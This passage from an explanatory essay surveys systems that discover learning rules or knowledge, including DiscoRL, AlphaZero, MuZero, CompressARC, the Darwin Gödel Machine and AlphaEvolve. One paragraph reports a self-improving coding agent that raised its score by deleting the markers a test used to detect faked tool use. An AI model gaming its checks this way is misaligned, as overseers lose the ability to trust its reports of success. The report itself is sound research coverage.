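AutoML-Zero's methods were short programs that a person could read with some effort. A neural network can also represent a learning rule, which gradient descent can then improve.

In reinforcement learning, an agent conventionally learns by predicting its future reward and favouring actions that turn out better than predicted. In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020) had a system learn both what an agent should predict and how the agent should learn from its predictions. The system found its own alternative to predicting future reward. Although the resulting rule was developed only in toy environments, agents using it learned to play Atari games at a "non-trivial" level.

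Five years later, a larger version beat many of the rules that people had designed. *disco rl* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025) summarises the work, which was published in *Nature*. The rule, DiscoRL, is a neural network that receives an agent's predictions and rewards and determines how the agent should change. It starts with random weights, so at first it is a random learning rule. Many agents then use it, each in its own environment. The system calculates how a small change in the rule would have affected the agents' later performance, and adjusts the rule accordingly. Gradient descent trains both the agents and the rule they share.

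Some of the agents' predictions had no predefined meaning. After training, these predictions contained information about upcoming large rewards and about how uncertain the agent's future choices would be. According to the *Nature* paper, the agents also made a conventional prediction of the value of each action, so the system did not have to discover everything.

A first version of the rule, Disco57, came from 57 Atari games. Its average score, leaving out the top and bottom quarters of the results, was 13.86 on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is a human player. That was better than any existing rule, including MuZero's. In a stronger test, it also did well on two collections of games it hadn't trained on, ProcGen and DMLab-30. A second version, Disco103, also trained on these collections and performed well on other games that were new to it. Training on more environments, and more varied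 ones, improved performance.

Discovering Disco57 took 64 hours on 1,024 cores of Google's TPU v3 chips. According to *GREMLIN* (2026), it used about 600 million steps per game, or 34.2 billion in all. *GREMLIN* repeats the procedure with about 225 million steps in total, roughly 150 times fewer, but the figures aren't directly comparable because Disco57's agents had to learn from images, while those in *GREMLIN* received short lists of numbers. *GREMLIN* also does not establish that its shorter training was long enough.

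This is the best evidence so far that a machine can discover a learning method of practical value without copying a human one. But the method is less general than it sounds, because people designed the networks, the games and the procedure that improves the rule. The rule stays fixed once training ends, and it doesn't improve the process of discovering rules. It also came from environments with a single learner. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) points out that when two agents learn together, each change in one alters what the other experiences.

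### AlphaZero and MuZero: knowledge without human games

AlphaZero's designers gave it a learning method but no human games to learn from. An earlier version, AlphaGo Zero, had already shown in 2017 that this could work. It learned Go entirely from games against itself, then won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. That version had started by imitating human games.

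AlphaZero, which David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind described in *Science* in 2018, used almost the same method for Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi. Its neural network takes a position and gives a probability *p_a* for each move *a* and an estimate *v* of the result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Before each move, a search runs 800 simulations of how the game might continue and concentrates on the moves that look best. After a game, training adjusts the network to reduce

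$$(z-v)^2-\sum_a \pi_a\log p_a$$

plus a small penalty for large weights. Here *z* is the actual result and *π_a* is the share of simulations that the search spent on move *a*. If the network gave a move a probability of 10% but the search spent 400 of its 800 simulations on it, training pushes the probability towards 50%. The next search starts with better probabilities and can look further along the promising lines.

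AlphaZero learned chess by playing 44 million games against itself in nine hours, on 5,000 of Google's TPU chips. It won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest in a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, a leading chess program.

Self-play also sets the order of the tasks, which OOPS leaves to the teacher. A beginner faces another beginner, and the opponent improves as fast as the learner. This works in two-player games, but most useful tasks don't come with an opponent of the right strength.

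AlphaZero learned knowledge of the games, which was stored in its network weights. People designed its network, search and learning rule, and these did not change. It also had the rules of each game, so it could simulate any line of play perfectly.

MuZero, from 2020, didn't use the game's rules in its search. It learned to turn a position or screen into a list of numbers, predict how each action would change the list, and estimate the reward, result and best move from it. It never had to reproduce the screen, so it could ignore details that don't affect play. It matched AlphaZero at all three board games and got the highest scores of its time across 57 Atari games. MuZero worked from the pixels, whereas MC-AIXI-CTW, which also learned its own model, had played Pacman using 16 hand-picked facts about the maze.

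MuZero needed 20 billion frames per Atari game, which is more than ten years of play at 60 frames a second. This was possible only because a computer could run the games much faster than that. MuZero learned a model of each game as well as how to play it. It also learned what to record in its internal state, which is a step towards discovering a memory, but people had fixed the size and structure of that state.

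### Learning a puzzle from the puzzle alone

An ARC puzzle consists of a few pairs of coloured grids and another grid whose partner is missing. To produce the missing grid, the solver has to work out a hidden rule, such as "shift every object one square to the right". François Chollet designed the first set, ARC-AGI-1, in 2019 to test how quickly a system can learn a new skill.

In *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, Liao and Gu (2025) built CompressARC, a solver that learns only from the puzzle it is solving. They started from Solomonoff's idea that the shortest program that produces the data is likely to continue it correctly. Searching for that program directly would take too long, so they fixed the program's outline and used gradient descent to find the rest.

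The program feeds random numbers into a small neural network, which gives a probability for every colour in every square. The lower the probability it gives the correct colour, the more bits the program needs to correct it. Suppose a grid has 100 squares and ten possible colours. If the network gives each correct colour a probability of 10%, specifying the grid takes 332 bits. If it gives each a probability of 99%, it takes about 1.5 bits. Specifying the random numbers also takes bits if they have to be unusual. Training reduces the total number of bits for the random numbers and the known grids. The unknown grid adds nothing to this total, whatever it contains, so the hope is that a network that has captured the rule will fill it in correctly.

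In one puzzle, the colour of each box depends on its direction from the centre. After 50 training steps, the network had copied the dividing lines. By step 200 it was drawing patches of colour between them, and by step 350 most boxes had the right colour.

CompressARC solved 20% of the 400 evaluation puzzles, with two guesses for each. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that it had only 76,000 weights and took about 20 minutes per puzzle on a single NVIDIA RTX 4070, a graphics card for home computers. OpenAI's language model o3, which was trained on internet-scale data, reached 87.5% on a different set of ARC puzzles in 2024.

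A more ordinary neural network, which also trained only on the target puzzle, solved 0.75%. The difference comes partly from the compression objective and partly from the network's design, and this comparison doesn't show how much each contributes. Liao and Gu say they "heavily engineered" the design. The network treats rotations, reflections and exchanges of colour alike, and has special operations for shifting a pattern by one square or extending it in a line. They used the public training puzzles to work out which operations would help, though the network wasn't trained on those puzzles. Some of its failures also follow from the design. For example, it can usually extend a pattern over a short distance but not a long one.

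The connection with short programs is looser than the paper's introduction suggests. Training minimises a quantity that leaves out the network's weights, although a complete program for each puzzle would have to contain them. At 16 bits each, the weights come to 1.2 million bits, while ten grids of 100 squares take about 3,300 bits to write out directly. The result is still surprising, because a network with far more weights than the puzzle has squares would normally just memorise it.

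CompressARC starts each puzzle with random weights and keeps nothing it learned from the previous one, so after 400 puzzles it is no better at learning than it was at the beginning. Liao and Gu, who designed it, did all the learning about how to learn ARC puzzles.

### Why most self-improving systems start from a trained model

A useful change to a program might be 500 characters long, or 4,000 bits. Typing characters at random has practically no chance of producing it. If a language model proposes changes and one in fifty works, finding a good one is as hard as searching for a program of less than six bits. The model can do this because it has learned which changes make sense from an enormous amount of human code. That solves much of the problem that stopped Lenat's program AM.

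The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues described in 2025, started with a simple coding agent, a program that gives a language model tools for reading and editing files. In each round, the system takes an agent from its archive, uses a language model to analyze that agent's failures, and has the agent rewrite its own code. It then tests the new version on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it still works. The original Gödel machine would have needed a proof that the change was useful before making it.

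After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of a set of real software problems, up from 20%. On a second benchmark, its score rose from 14% to 31%. A run took about two weeks and cost around $22,000. The changes included better editing tools, a step that compares several solutions, and a record of earlier attempts and why they failed. Some good agents descended from weak versions in the archive, which a system that kept only its current best would have discarded.

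Passing a test is much easier than finding a proof, but tests are also easier to cheat. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues rewarded agents for no longer pretending to have used tools. One agent got a high score by removing the markers the test used to detect the pretence. A Gödel machine whose axioms described the real goal could not have done this, but such axioms would have been very difficult to write.

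AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in the same year, changes programs for other purposes. A person provides a starting program and an automatic way to score it. Gemini language models generate edits, and the system keeps the better programs as the basis for further edits. Applying Strassen's 1969 method twice gives the product of two 4 × 4 matrices in 49 multiplications. AlphaEvolve found a way to do it in 48 for matrices of complex numbers.

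AlphaEvolve also sped up part of the software that trains Gemini, which shortened training by about 1%. The system thus helped slightly to improve the models it runs on. Halving the training time would take 69 successive savings of 1%.

Successors in 2026 have moved closer to changing the learning method itself. *Discovering Multi-Agent Learning Algorithms with LLMs* uses AlphaEvolve to find new ways for agents to learn games with hidden information, such as poker. It reports a new version of a standard method in which a player tracks how much better each alternative would have been. AlphaEvolve changed how quickly the player discounts old experience, and the new version beat the best existing methods. *Hyperagents*, by Zhang and another group of colleagues, extends the Darwin Gödel Machine so that the system can also rewrite the part that proposes changes. The system added a persistent memory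 and a way to track its own performance, both of which also helped in other domains.

### What each system started with

| System | What people supplied | Test of success | Human data | What the system found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero (2018) | Rules, network design, search, learning method | Game result | None | Knowledge |
| AutoML-Zero (2020) | 65 operations, three-part outline, types of memory | Accuracy after learning | Labelled pictures | Learning method |
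| MuZero (2020) | Running games, network design, search, learning method | Score or game result | None | Knowledge, including a model of each game |
| DiscoRL (2025) | Network designs, method for improving the rule, up to 103 environments | Reward | None | Learning rule |
| CompressARC (2025) | Specialised network, learning method | Short description of the puzzle | Only the puzzle | Knowledge of one puzzle |
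| Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) | Language model, first agent, rules for the archive | Programming tests | Text and code behind the model | Better tools and procedures, a record of attempts |
| AlphaEvolve (2025) | Language models, first program | Automatic score | Text and code behind the models | Better algorithms and faster code |

The seeded systems show that a program can make useful changes to itself, using tests instead of proofs, and that some changes help it make others. When Zhang and colleagues kept using the original agent to write all the changes, the final scores were lower. But 80 rounds are too few to show whether improvements get easier or harder to find, and the underlying language model never changed.

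Systems built on a trained language model provide almost no evidence about learning from nothing. The Darwin Gödel Machine reached its result in 80 rounds, while AutoML-Zero tried trillions of programs to reach a much simpler result. The tasks are too different for an exact comparison, but most of that gap comes from what the language model had already learned from people. This prior learning matters most for memory. None of the systems without a trained model invented a new way to organise what it had learned. The Darwin Gödel Machine did add a record of past attempts, but its model had already been trained on human descriptions of logs and notebooks.

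Seeded learners also dominate for an economic reason. Companies have already paid to train the models, and anyone can rent one for much less than the cost of rediscovering what it contains. Most of the tasks that customers pay for involve human language or code, which a blank-slate learner would have to learn anyway.

### Betting against human data

Some of the researchers behind these results think the reliance on human data will end. David Silver and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, argued this in their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They predict that agents will learn mainly from the consequences of their own actions, over months or years, and that this experience will far outgrow the supply of human data.

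"Welcome to the Era of Experience" mainly argues that imitation passes on human mistakes. An agent that had learned to reason from people 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical event by spirits, and one that had learned from people 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. To do better, an agent needs to make predictions, act on them and see what happens. AlphaGo Zero supports this, because it won 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had started with human games. DiscoRL supports the same point for learning methods.

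The evidence is much stronger for games than for the rest of the world, because a game can run millions of times and always has a clear result. The essay proposes rewards that an agent can measure, such as a person's heart rate or exam results, and using feedback from users to decide which measurements matter. That would give a learner many more tests of success, though people would still have to notice when a measurement stops reflecting what they want.

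AlphaProof, DeepMind's system for mathematical proofs and one of the essay's leading examples, also started with human data. It began with about 100,000 proofs written by people, then produced about 100 million of its own. The case for learning from experience doesn't depend on starting with nothing, because an agent could begin with human data and then go beyond it.

Silver has since left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, a London company that raised $1.1 billion in April 2026. He now takes the more radical position that language models are fundamentally limited because they build on human knowledge. He wants an "endlessly learning superintelligence that self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge", as The Decoder quotes him in *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*. In June the company chose Google Cloud to supply its computing, including Nvidia's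 Vera Rubin chips, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*.

Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* that the company's value had reached $5 billion by September. The new "cofounders" include Junhyuk Oh, the first author of the DiscoRL paper, and Wojciech Czarnecki, who worked with him on the 2020 rule. With these two on the team, the company may well try to discover learning methods as well as knowledge, but that is a guess.

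Sutton founded Oak Lab in Toronto in July 2026 with his former student Khurram Javed. He calls today's deep learning methods "weak and inefficient" and wants to rework them from the ground up, according to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*. The lab plans algorithms that "learn in real time without storing or replaying data", as quoted in The Indian Express' *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton’s new venture*. AIXI, by contrast, keeps its entire history, and MuZero trains repeatedly on stored games. An agent that can't go back to its data has to decide at once what is worth remembering, so the organisation of memory matters more in Oak Lab's approach.

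Sutton and Javed also object to training on synthetic data. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* summarises an interview in which they call it "a big mistake" because the world is far more complex than any simulator. This is the big world hypothesis, and it counts against relying on the perfect simulators that made AlphaZero possible. Giving up simulators also makes their task harder, since a robot in the real world can't gain ten years of experience in a day.

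In 2025 Sutton had outlined an architecture with almost the same name, OaK. Its agent would start without knowledge of its world and learn everything while it runs. It would adjust a separate learning rate for every weight, a simple form of metalearning, and set its own subtasks. But it would follow a sequence designed by Sutton, in which it constructs a feature, sets itself the task of achieving that feature, learns a way to do so, learns to predict the outcome, and uses the prediction in planning.

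The lab's long-term goal is an agent with a trillion parameters that learns and plans on 20 watts, about the power of a human brain. One learning step through a network of that size takes roughly 6 × 10^12 operations if it uses every parameter. The best AI chips perform about 10^12 operations per joule, so 20 watts would allow about three steps a second, not counting the energy needed to move the parameters in and out of memory. The power target is therefore more plausible than it sounds, especially if each step uses only part of the network. This estimate doesn't cover whether anyone can make such an agent learn well, and neither Oak Lab nor Ineffable Intelligence appears to have published any experimental results yet.
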